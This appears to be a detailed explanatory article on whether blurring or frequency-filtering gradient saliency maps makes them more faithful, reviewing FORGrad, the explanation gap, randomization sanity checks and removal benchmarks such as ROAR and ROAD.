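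A gradient map is faithful at region scale if it correctly predicts the effect of input changes that vary little over the width of the filter. It is faithful at pixel scale if it also does so for sharper changes. Filtering preserves region-scale faithfulness but loses pixel-scale faithfulness, and researchers disagree about whether this loss matters. Muzellec and colleagues argue that the filter removes noise and so makes the map a better guide to the model's decisions. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the filtered map explains a smoother model than the real one.

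### How FORGrad chooses what to remove

FORGrad, Muzellec and colleagues' filter, works on the gradient before the explanation method uses it. It uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the gradient as a sum of waves, removes the waves above a cut-off frequency, and transforms the rest back into an image-sized array. The explanation method then continues as usual, for example by multiplying the filtered gradient by the photograph.

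The cut-off is measured in cycles per image, and a lower cut-off gives a smoother gradient. Muzellec and colleagues tried values from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down to almost zero. They scored each cut-off on 1,280 ImageNet photographs by insertion minus deletion, which is the network's average confidence as pixels are added in order of attribution, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the same order. For each combination of network and explanation method, they kept the cut-off with the highest average score.

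In their example for input times gradient on ResNet50, the best cut-off is 10 cycles per image, and at a cut-off of 5 the map becomes too diffuse to read. On an image 224 pixels wide, the finest pattern left by a cut-off of 10 repeats about every 22 pixels. A Gaussian blur with a σ of about 4 pixels would halve the amplitude of that pattern.

The best cut-off varied between explanation methods on the same network and between versions of ResNet. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that FORGrad still uses the same cut-off for every image.

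### What the scores show

Muzellec and colleagues then scored the maps on a different set of 1,280 photographs. They also tested a version that filters the finished map instead of the gradient. The table gives insertion minus deletion for ResNet50:

| Explanation method | No filter | Finished map filtered | Gradient filtered (FORGrad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (Saliency) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
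| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Like SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad use noisy copies of the image, but SquareGrad averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. For comparison, Grad-CAM scored 0.31 and RISE 0.41. RISE took 626 seconds for 100 images, while SmoothGrad with FORGrad took 48.

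FORGrad improved five of the seven methods, with large gains for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. But SquareGrad scored almost as high without a filter (0.36) as SmoothGrad did with one (0.37), so removing high frequencies is not the only way to raise this score.

Filtering the finished map, which is what people usually mean by smoothing a map, produced a little over half of FORGrad's average gain, but only about a third of its gain for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. With these two methods, FORGrad filters the gradient before the multiplication step. The finished map therefore keeps some of the photograph's fine detail, so the higher scores did not come from making the whole map smooth.

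With Integrated Gradients, FORGrad filters the gradients before they are multiplied by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the attributions no longer add up to the network's change in output. By the identity above, they add up to what the unfiltered gradients would give for a smoothed version of that difference. Blurring the finished map instead would preserve the total attribution.

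Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the same kind of score that they later reported. They used separate photographs for the two steps, which keeps the cut-off from fitting the quirks of particular images, but the comparison is still uneven because the unfiltered methods had no setting tuned for this score. The tuned cut-off also did not always improve the score on new images. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07 with FORGrad, even though the tuning could have left the maps unfiltered.

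Scores that were not used in the tuning gave mixed results. μFidelity replaces random sets of pixels and measures how well their total attribution predicts the drop in the network's output. Filtering barely changed it, from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to μFidelity's bias toward high-frequency maps. They also found that the cut-off with the best insertion and deletion scores did not always have the best μFidelity, so which filter counts as most faithful depends on the test.

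Stability, measured as the distance between the maps for an image and for a slightly noisy copy (lower is better), improved for most methods. The distance fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for the plain gradient but rose from 0.72 to 0.76 for Integrated Gradients. Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

The size of the gain also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros, FORGrad's improvement to the score fell from 0.14 to 0.03 for SmoothGrad and from 0.07 to 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient's score still rose by about 0.1. They concluded that the filter remained effective. It did still raise all three scores, but their conclusion does not extend to the size of the gains.

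The effect was smaller on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. The plain gradient rose from 0.09 to 0.10, Integrated Gradients from 0.19 to 0.21, and SmoothGrad from 0.11 to 0.17.

### Do the removed frequencies affect the output?

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels. To test the gradient itself, Muzellec and colleagues used it to predict how the output would change when the image changed slightly. This is the test mentioned earlier in connection with the scattered dots. They compared the error of a filtered gradient, $\nabla_c f$, with that of the full one:

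$$\frac{\lVert f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)-\varepsilon\cdot\nabla_c f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)-\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)\rVert}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the filtered gradient predicts the output as well as the full gradient does. The ratio stayed close to 1 in tests with cut-offs $c$ down to 5 and image changes of several sizes.

Errors were clearly higher for three controls that contained no useful information: a gradient of zeros, the real gradient with its pixels shuffled, and random noise. For ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, Muzellec and colleagues reported that the zeros and the shuffled gradient had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. They added a fourth control for these networks, a smooth bright blob in a random position, and its error was at least twice as high. So the filtered gradient's low frequencies contained real information about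 the network, and smoothness alone does not explain its low error.

The test is much weaker evidence that the high frequencies contain none, because its result depends on which image changes it includes. If it included only smooth changes, the ratio would be 1 even for the row of ten pixels.

The result also does not extend to large changes. Someone who asks why the network chose "fireboat" usually wants to know what would happen without the water jets, and removing a jet is a large change. The gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the effect of such a change, with or without a filter. For instance, the raw and filtered gradients are both zero, and so uninformative, on the flat part of the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate Integrated Gradients.

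### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A map that describes a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively, from the layer nearest the output down to the one nearest the image, or in a single layer with the others left intact. After each change, they computed a new map and measured its similarity to the original. XRAI later failed this test in the medical comparison described earlier.

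The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which can look like a convincing explanation even though it uses no model.

The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on whether the maps kept the signs of the attributions. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the similarity stayed high. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed when the signs were kept. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients came from ignoring signs and including pixels whose attribution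 is zero because of the baseline. When they corrected both, the maps from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. A filter that works on absolute values therefore starts from a version of the map that looks much less dependent on the model.

Muzellec and colleagues repeated the check on ResNet50 with FORGrad and presented the maps as pictures. The filter did not change which methods passed. This rules out one serious worry, that the filtered maps show only the general shape of the photograph. But the check is easy to pass, and the filter itself affects how easy it is.

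Suppose the maps of a trained and a randomized network share a smooth pattern, perhaps because both networks respond more to the bird than to the sky. Each map also has independent noise with nine times the variance of the shared pattern. The correlation between the raw maps is only 0.10, so the method seems to pass the randomization test. A Gaussian blur with σ = 4 leaves a broad pattern nearly intact but divides the variance of pixel noise by about 200. The correlation rises to 0.96, so the method seems to fail, although the blur added nothing to either map.

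*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. Two maps of unrelated noise get close to the best possible result on the check, so noisy methods have an advantage. A raw map can pass partly because it is noisy, and a filtered map with a higher similarity is not necessarily less faithful.

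Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should stay somewhat similar when some of the weights are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so it should stay dark in the map. In a ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left many of the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, because the connections that skip the layer still carried most of the signal. An explanation that changed completely would have been wrong. They conclude that the check can show whether a map depends on the learned weights at all, but cannot rank methods that pass it.

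Tests with random weights also weaken one argument for filtering. Muzellec and colleagues treat the checkerboard in an untrained network as a sign that high frequencies come from the architecture. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) measures importance with wavelets, small wave-like patterns that each have a position and a scale, so it scores coarse and fine structure separately. Its attributions changed markedly when the weights were randomized, but coarse scales still received more importance than fine ones at every stage. If a feature that survives randomization is an artifact, some of the smooth content that a filter keeps is an artifact too.

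### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the view that a smoothed explanation is the gradient of a different model, which they call a surrogate. SmoothGrad's surrogate, for example, is the original model averaged over noisy inputs. They define the explanation gap between a model $f$ and a surrogate $\tilde f$ as

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int_{\mathcal X}\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert^2\,dx$$

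where $\mathcal X$ is the training data. The gap adds up, over many images, the squared difference between the two gradients. It is zero for the plain gradient, which uses no surrogate.

In the row of ten pixels, the raw gradient differs from the filtered one by 5 at every pixel, so the squared difference is 25. The average squared value of the raw gradient is 26. By this measure the filter discards 96% of the gradient, yet the filtered gradient still predicts the effect of a uniform brightening exactly. The explanation gap therefore measures faithfulness at the scale of single pixels, and a map with a large gap can still be accurate at the scale of regions.

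Most explanation methods do not specify their surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues could not calculate the gap directly. As a substitute, they measured how much a map's average spatial frequency differs from the plain gradient's, again after ranking the pixels. The absolute differences, based on averages over 1,000 images, were:

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
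| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

The small network was trained on Imagenette and the other two on ImageNet. Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that the values are mainly useful for comparing methods, and that gaps on different datasets are not directly comparable. Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. On ResNet50, its gap is about half the plain gradient's average frequency of 0.263. SmoothGrad changes the average frequency by 27% on the small network but by only 6% on ResNet50, so how far a method departs from the raw gradient can depend on the model.

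The substitute misses many differences between maps. Turning a map upside down leaves its average frequency unchanged, so the measured gap would be zero even though the highlights are in the wrong places. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that shifts and rotations don't affect the measure, but this also means that two maps with a small gap may not match. Integrated Gradients has a small gap because its maps are about as grainy as the plain gradient's, but the two methods can still mark different pixels as important.

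A large explanation gap shows that a method has changed the map, but whether the change makes the map less faithful depends on the standard. The explanation gap treats the raw gradient as perfectly faithful by definition, which Muzellec and colleagues dispute. Other measures test different properties and can disagree with it. Grad-CAM has the largest gap on ResNet50, yet it passes the weight-randomization check and beats the plain gradient on insertion and deletion, 0.31 to 0.18.

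The link between average frequency and the true gap also depends on theory that holds only approximately. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive the link for images, where neighboring pixels tend to be similar, using a simplified mathematical description of neural networks. They advise caution where real networks depart from that description.

They propose making the model smoother instead of the map. The rounded ReLU described earlier does this, and the explanation gap stays at zero because nobody has altered the map. However, the smoother networks were less accurate on new images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) takes a related approach, putting Gaussian filters between the network's layers during training. In both cases, a smooth map describes the model that people use.

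### Which model does a blurred map describe?

Mehrpanah and colleagues list a spatial Gaussian blur among the ways to create a surrogate, but they measured other methods. The comparison with SmoothGrad is only partly right, because SmoothGrad's signed average is the exact gradient of one smoothed model at every image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that this is not true if one takes absolute values before averaging.

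A blurred gradient map usually has no such model behind it. The exception is a linear model, where blurring the map gives the weights of a model that first blurs the photograph and then applies the original weights. For a deep network $f$, the gradient of such a model is

$$\nabla_x\, f(Kx)=K\,\nabla f(Kx)$$

which means computing the gradient at the blurred photograph and then blurring the result. An ordinary blurred map starts from the gradient at the sharp photograph. The two can differ a great deal, because the network may respond to a blurry fireboat quite differently from a sharp one.

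In general, the blurred gradients are not those of any other single model either. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and where two pieces meet, their gradients can differ only in the direction perpendicular to the border between them. Blurring usually changes the direction of that difference, so pieces with the blurred gradients no longer fit together into one continuous function.

For any one image, the blurred map is still exact for smooth changes. But blurred maps for different images, taken together, should not be read as describing a single simpler model that could replace the network.

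The usual justification for smoothing also needs further assumptions to apply to a blur. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) argues that the gradient may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so its average over nearby inputs is more meaningful than its value at one point. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses the same reasoning. This reasoning supports averaging over slightly different images, as SmoothGrad does. A spatial blur suppresses the same fluctuations only if they are largely independent from pixel to pixel. It also averages out stable differences between pixels, such as those between the two sides of an edge.

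### Claims that a filtered map can support

A filtered map can support the claim that one region had a larger net effect on the output than another, if both regions are much wider than the filter and the filter worked on signed values. In a blurred Integrated Gradients map, the attributions inside a region still add up to roughly that region's share of the change in output, apart from some leakage at its border.

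The model may still be sensitive to an area that is dark in a filtered map. If the gradient in a patch of background alternates between 5 and −5, the filtered map is zero there, but brightening the pixels with positive gradients and darkening the others would still change the model's output.

For the same reason, a filtered map is little help in judging whether small manipulations could change the output. For the row of ten pixels, a second model whose gradient is 1 at every pixel would have the same filtered map as the first. If an attacker brightens every other pixel by 0.01 and darkens the rest by the same amount, the first model's score rises by 0.50, while the second model's does not change. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that smoothing can produce the same explanation for models that behave differently, and they cite earlier work in which changing a single pixel changed a network's label.

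Claims about what would happen without an object need to be tested on the model, because removing an object is a large change. Removing pixels one at a time is unsuitable for this test. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* that an object remains easy to recognize when one pixel is missing, so this method can make every pixel look unimportant. Testing every combination of pixels is infeasible, so in practice researchers remove patches.

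Binder and colleagues ran a patch test on three convolutional networks. They averaged each map's scores over small squares, 8 or 15 pixels wide, then replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares, one at a time, with the same squares from a blurred copy of the photograph. A steep fall in the network's confidence meant the map had picked regions that mattered. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation does badly on the weight-randomization check, so a map can select influential regions while depending very little on what the network has learned, perhaps because edges matter to almost any image classifier.

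Khakzar and colleagues reached a different conclusion about guided backpropagation. When they removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network, the highlighted features turned out to be unimportant for learning the task. Their test measures what a new network needs, whereas the patch test measures what the existing network used, which is closer to what a saliency map is meant to show. But the patch test can underestimate the importance of color, because a blurred patch keeps its average color. If a network recognizes a fire engine mainly by its red paint, blurring the paint will hardly affect the output, and the region will look less important than it is.

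## Do better benchmark scores show that a blurred map is better?

A better score does not by itself show that a blurred map is better, because scores on several common benchmarks depend partly on how the highlighted pixels are arranged. A solid patch and a scatter of dots can cover the same share of an image and get very different scores, even if neither has anything to do with the model. The patch scores higher on some benchmarks and the dots on others.

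### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a widely used version of the removal test with retraining. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average value of each color channel, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is a better score, because it means the map picked out information about the label that the new network could not find elsewhere in the image.

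When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

On ROAR, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad didn't help. Only SquareGrad and VarGrad did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image. They left the reason for the advantage to future work.

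One possible reason is that neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a network can often infer a single missing pixel from those around it. It cannot do this when a whole object is missing, such as a bird against the sky.

### ROAD fills the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest leaves a hole on the object's side, so the new network can work out the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy then stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the shape of the removed area reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

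Their alternative, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the hole hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbors are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

Retraining then makes little difference to the ranking of explanation methods. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. ROAD is also more consistent between the two removal orders, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.58 with its fill but were unrelated with a fixed fill color.

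Removing a patch still differs from removing scattered dots under ROAD, and ROAD may increase the difference. It replaces an isolated missing pixel with the average of its eight intact neighbors, which is usually close to the original value. It fills the inside of a missing patch with a smooth blend of the colors at the border, which erases whatever the patch contained.

### A random block beats random pixels

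Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this difference with two kinds of removal that ignore the model. One removes random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One random block |
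|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

A block that covers 10% of the image lowers accuracy more than random pixels that cover 70%. By ROAR's rule, the block is by far the better explanation, although neither contains any information about the network. Blurring makes a map's top-scoring pixels clump together, so it could improve the map's ROAR score through the arrangement of those pixels alone.

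### A filter cannot add information about the model

Song and colleagues support this suspicion with the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Under this inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$.

Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the raw map, and $Z$ everything on the model's side, meaning the function that the network computes and the choice of explanation method. A filter turns $A$ into $\tilde A$ using only the map itself and, if needed, some random numbers. Their first theorem is

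$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The inequality is conditioned on the image $X$, so it compares how much information the two maps contain about the model for the same image. The same limit applies to anything computed from the filtered map and the image, including the altered image that ROAR produces.

The ROAR score, however, depends on $I(X';Y)$, the information that the altered image $X'$ still carries about the label $Y$, and lower is better. A filter that cannot increase what the map reveals about the model may still lower $I(X';Y)$. The second theorem, proved by an example with two pixels, states that a filter can improve the score even while it erases everything the map reveals about the model.

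The image has two pixels, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals the first pixel. $Z$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability and determines which pixel the map scores higher. The map is $(2,1)$ if $Z=1$ and $(1,2)$ if $Z=2$, so it reveals $Z$ completely. ROAR sets the higher-scoring pixel to zero.

If $Z=1$, ROAR removes the first pixel. The second has nothing to do with the label, so a new classifier can only guess and gets 50% right. If $Z=2$, ROAR removes the second pixel. The first still reveals the label, so the classifier gets 100% right. The average accuracy is 75%.

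The filter in the example replaces a map $(a_1,a_2)$ with $(a_1+a_2,\;a_1+a_2-0.5)$. Both maps become $(3,\;2.5)$, which contains no information about $Z$. ROAR then always removes the first pixel, and accuracy is always 50%. The filtered map gets the best possible score even though it is the same for every model.

This filter is contrived because, unlike a blur, it treats the two pixels differently, and it happens to favor the one that holds the label. The example proves that the failure is possible, but only experiments can show whether ordinary blurring causes it.

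The first theorem also allows the two sides to be equal, and for a Gaussian blur they may be. A Gaussian blur shrinks every wave in the map but reduces none to exactly zero, so with exact numbers one could recover the raw map. Song and colleagues describe filtered maps as carrying less information about the model. That can be true of a max filter, which permanently discards values, but for a narrow Gaussian it depends on rounding. They need only the weaker claim that the filter adds no information.

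### Ordinary filters improve the score too

Song and colleagues then tested two ordinary filters, a max filter 3 pixels wide and a Gaussian blur with σ = 1. They used CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. For nine kinds of map, they removed 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels and averaged the accuracy over five trials. This gave 81 comparisons between filtered and raw maps for each filter and benchmark. The table shows how often the filter lowered the accuracy, which counts as an improvement:

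| Benchmark | Max filter | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. The 81 comparisons are not independent, since the same maps appear at all three removal levels. Still, a filter with no systematic effect would be very unlikely to lower accuracy so consistently.

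At least one of the nine kinds of map was a baseline that does not depend on the model, either an edge map or random pixels. Such a baseline accounts for nine of the 81 comparisons. The Gaussian blur failed to lower ROAR accuracy in only five comparisons overall, so it must have improved the baseline's score at least four times. Those improvements cannot have come from information about the model, because the baseline contains none.

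Grad-CAM was the exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets. This fits the explanation, because a narrow filter barely changes such coarse maps.

Song and colleagues also compared the raw maps of different methods by their total variation, the summed difference between neighboring values. If highlighted pixels count as 1 and all others as 0, a 10-by-10 block has a total variation of 40, while 100 isolated pixels have 400. Methods whose maps had lower total variation also had lower ROAR accuracy. A straight-line fit gave an $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.95, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed, so total variation alone accounted for at least 82% of the variance in accuracy between methods.

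This correlation could exist even if smoothness itself doesn't raise scores, because a method that correctly finds whole objects will also produce smoother maps than one that marks random dots. The filter experiments are stronger evidence because they change a map's smoothness without changing the method that produced it.

An earlier result suggests the same thing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) proposed a method that did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR with CIFAR-10. Its authors suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps, so they smoothed their own, and the difference almost disappeared.

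### A better score can still reflect a better map

The theorem doesn't rule out that a blurred map is more useful than the original. If someone shuffles a map's pixels in a fixed, known order, the shuffled map contains exactly as much information about the model as the original, but nobody can read it. Unshuffling the pixels adds no information, but it makes the map usable as an explanation again.

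A blur can help in a similar way if the scatter in a map is noise. Suppose every pixel in an important region has a true score of 1, every other pixel has a true score of 0, and each score has independent noise added with a standard deviation of 2. In the raw map, an important pixel outranks an unimportant one only 64% of the time. After a blur with σ = 1, this rises to about 90%, except near the region's edges. ROAR would then remove more of the important pixels, and the better score would reflect a real improvement in the map.

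Both effects can occur at once, and the score does not separate them. When a test retrains the network, even a deserved improvement is weak evidence of what the original network used. Song and colleagues warn against ranking methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, but they do not advise against using these tests.

### μFidelity and deletion favor dots

Muzellec and colleagues checked their own metrics for a bias of this kind, using 1,000 random maps of each of two types. The smooth maps had a single bright blob in a random place. For the scattered maps, they took the pixels of such a blob and spread them over the image. The table compares their scores on ResNet50 with those of real gradient maps:

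| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.390 |
| Random, smooth | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.140 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.310 |

On μFidelity, the scattered maps score more than twice as high as the smooth ones and about 80% as high as the gradient, even though they have no connection to the network. If all the random sets of pixels that μFidelity replaces are the same size, a map unrelated to the model should score about zero on average, so the score of 0.310 is a reason to distrust the metric, or this version of it, even for unblurred maps.

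Muzellec and colleagues saw no apparent bias in insertion minus deletion, but the deletion scores differ a lot. The scattered maps do almost as well as the real gradient, while the smooth maps do much worse. The 0.059 difference in the combined score is over half of the 0.10 that FORGrad added to the plain gradient's score. If the same bias affects real maps, it worked against FORGrad, which makes that gain more convincing.

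Deletion thus favors dots while ROAR favors patches, probably because deletion does not retrain the network. A photograph sprinkled with black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence drops sharply even if the black pixels hide little. Retraining lets the network adapt to the black pixels and infer the hidden content from neighboring pixels.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) also found worse deletion scores after smoothing, in networks that detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Two ways of smoothing inside the network raised the deletion score by 16.2% and 44.2%. The first improved the insertion score by 0.84%, and the second worsened it by 7.02%. The paper suggests that another of its smoothed models did worse on deletion because downsampling makes some pixels count more than others in the original network. If so, smoothing hides part of a checkerboard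 pattern that correctly shows which pixels are most effective to delete.

### Insertion can favor smooth maps

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the same change can improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score. Its proposed method masks the cells of a grid and measures how strongly the output depends on each one, so a finer grid gives a sharper map. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing the grid from 6 by 6 cells to 10 by 10 improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

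According to the paper, a map scores better on deletion when it marks the most important spot precisely. Insertion starts from a black image, where a more spread-out map adds useful context sooner. Changing the grid size affects more than smoothness, because a finer grid also gives the method more cells to estimate.

Insertion changed much more than deletion, so insertion minus deletion is higher for the coarser map here, at 0.305 compared with 0.250. With the random maps, it was higher for the dots. The two results are compatible if a smooth patch raises the insertion score only when it lies on the object, since a random blob often doesn't.

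Muzellec and colleagues' statistical analysis of FORGrad fits this pattern. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect of the filter than no effect. The factor was 11.3 for insertion but 1.8 for deletion, well below the 5 that they describe as substantial evidence.

The starting image also matters. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) warns that the model may respond to the shapes of pixel groups inserted into an empty canvas. Its method therefore starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens the selected regions, which leaves less of an artificial outline.

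### Would a newer benchmark solve the problem?

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both unfamiliar inputs and the leak that Rong and colleagues found. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on images with randomly removed pixels or patches. This step used no saliency map, so the same copy could test every explanation method. To evaluate a map, they removed a random part of its top-scoring pixels, never more than the share removed during fine-tuning, so the copy had been trained on similar damage.

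The random removal might also reduce the advantage of smooth maps. If the test removes only half of the pixels in a highlighted block, most of the missing pixels still have intact neighbors, and the network can fill the gaps much as it does with random dots. Confirming this would require a test with blurred and unblurred maps.

Zheng and colleagues tested their benchmark, F-Fidelity, by damaging an explanation method step by step with random changes, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did. But random changes probably make a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a metric that simply gave smoother maps higher scores might also recover the ranking.

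### Controls for a fair comparison

The most direct control is to apply the same filter to maps that don't depend on the model. Suppose blurring lowers ROAR accuracy from 0.70 to 0.60 for a gradient map and from 0.71 to 0.63 for a map of random scores. Then most of the gradient map's improvement could have come from the arrangement of its pixels. Edge maps are a harder control because a blurred edge map tends to highlight detailed objects against plain backgrounds, so it may remove real evidence even though it doesn't use the network.

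Hooker and colleagues used both controls but did not blur them. SquareGrad and VarGrad therefore only had to do better than scattered random pixels, which is easy if random blocks do as much damage on other datasets as they did on CUB-200.

Using the same filter width does not make two maps equally smooth. A blur with σ = 1 changes a gradient map a lot but barely changes a Grad-CAM map. To compare two methods at equal smoothness, one can blur the rougher map until both have the same total variation, or score each method at several widths and plot the scores against total variation. Multiplying a map by ten also multiplies its total variation by ten, so total variation should be measured on maps with a common scale or, better, on masks with the same number of highlighted pixels.

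Another way to match smoothness is to give each photograph the map of a different photograph. The borrowed maps have the same shapes and total variation but mostly highlight the wrong places. If they score nearly as well as the correct maps, either the scores depend mainly on shape or the objects are usually in the same part of the picture.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the ROAR score, so that readers can see whether the best methods are just the smoothest. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes also measuring sparsity, which is a map's highest score divided by its average score. Sparsity complements insertion and deletion, which use only the order of the pixels. A blur with σ = 4 lowers the sparsity from about 346 to 17 in the earlier example, where a map 224 pixels wide contains a 60 by 60 block of ones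 with a central pixel of 25. But shuffling a map's pixels leaves its sparsity unchanged, so sparsity cannot replace total variation as a measure of smoothness.

Reporting insertion and deletion separately also helps, as does adding a test with retraining, such as ROAR. If a blurred map improves on ROAR but gets worse on deletion, its shape alone may explain the ROAR gain. If it improves on both, and by more than equally smooth random maps do, shape is a much less likely explanation.

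## Can a map show more of the evidence and keep its fine detail?

A map can show more of the evidence and keep much of its fine detail, but usually not through a filter that uses only the map, because you can't tell from the scores alone which dots are evidence and which are noise. Some alternatives also use edges in the photograph, which show where objects end but not what the model used. Others run the model on altered copies of the image, which takes longer but measures the model's response. Another option is to train a network to give clearer raw maps, but those maps describe a different model.

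### Filters that stop at edges

A bilateral filter averages neighboring pixels like a Gaussian blur, but gives little weight to neighbors across an edge. If $M(q)$ is the raw score of pixel $q$, the filtered score of pixel $p$ is

$$\tilde M(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q e^{-\lVert p-q\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\;e^{-(I(p)-I(q))^2/2\sigma_r^2}\;M(q)$$

The first exponential is the usual Gaussian weight for distance, with $\sigma_s$ as the filter width. The second falls as the difference between the two pixels in a guide image $I$ grows, and $\sigma_r$ sets how large a difference counts as an edge. $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. With $\sigma_r$ = 20 gray levels, a neighbor that differs by 10 levels keeps 88% of its weight, and one that differs by 60 levels keeps about 1%.

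The guide can be the saliency map itself, but the filter then often preserves the wrong pixels. In the earlier example of a block of ones with a central pixel of 25, a filter with $\sigma_r$ = 2 treats the central pixel as an edge and leaves it at 25, so the rest of the block stays too dark to see. Averaging that pixel away requires a $\sigma_r$ of roughly 24, which also blurs the block's edges, where the scores differ by only 1.

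Using the photograph as the guide avoids this problem, because the lone pixel fades if the photograph is uniform around it. It also helps show which side of a boundary mattered. Suppose a network relies on a strip of pixels just inside the edge of a heart, and the heart and lung differ by 60 gray levels. Almost none of the attribution then spreads into the lung, whereas a Gaussian blur with σ = 4 puts about a third of it there.

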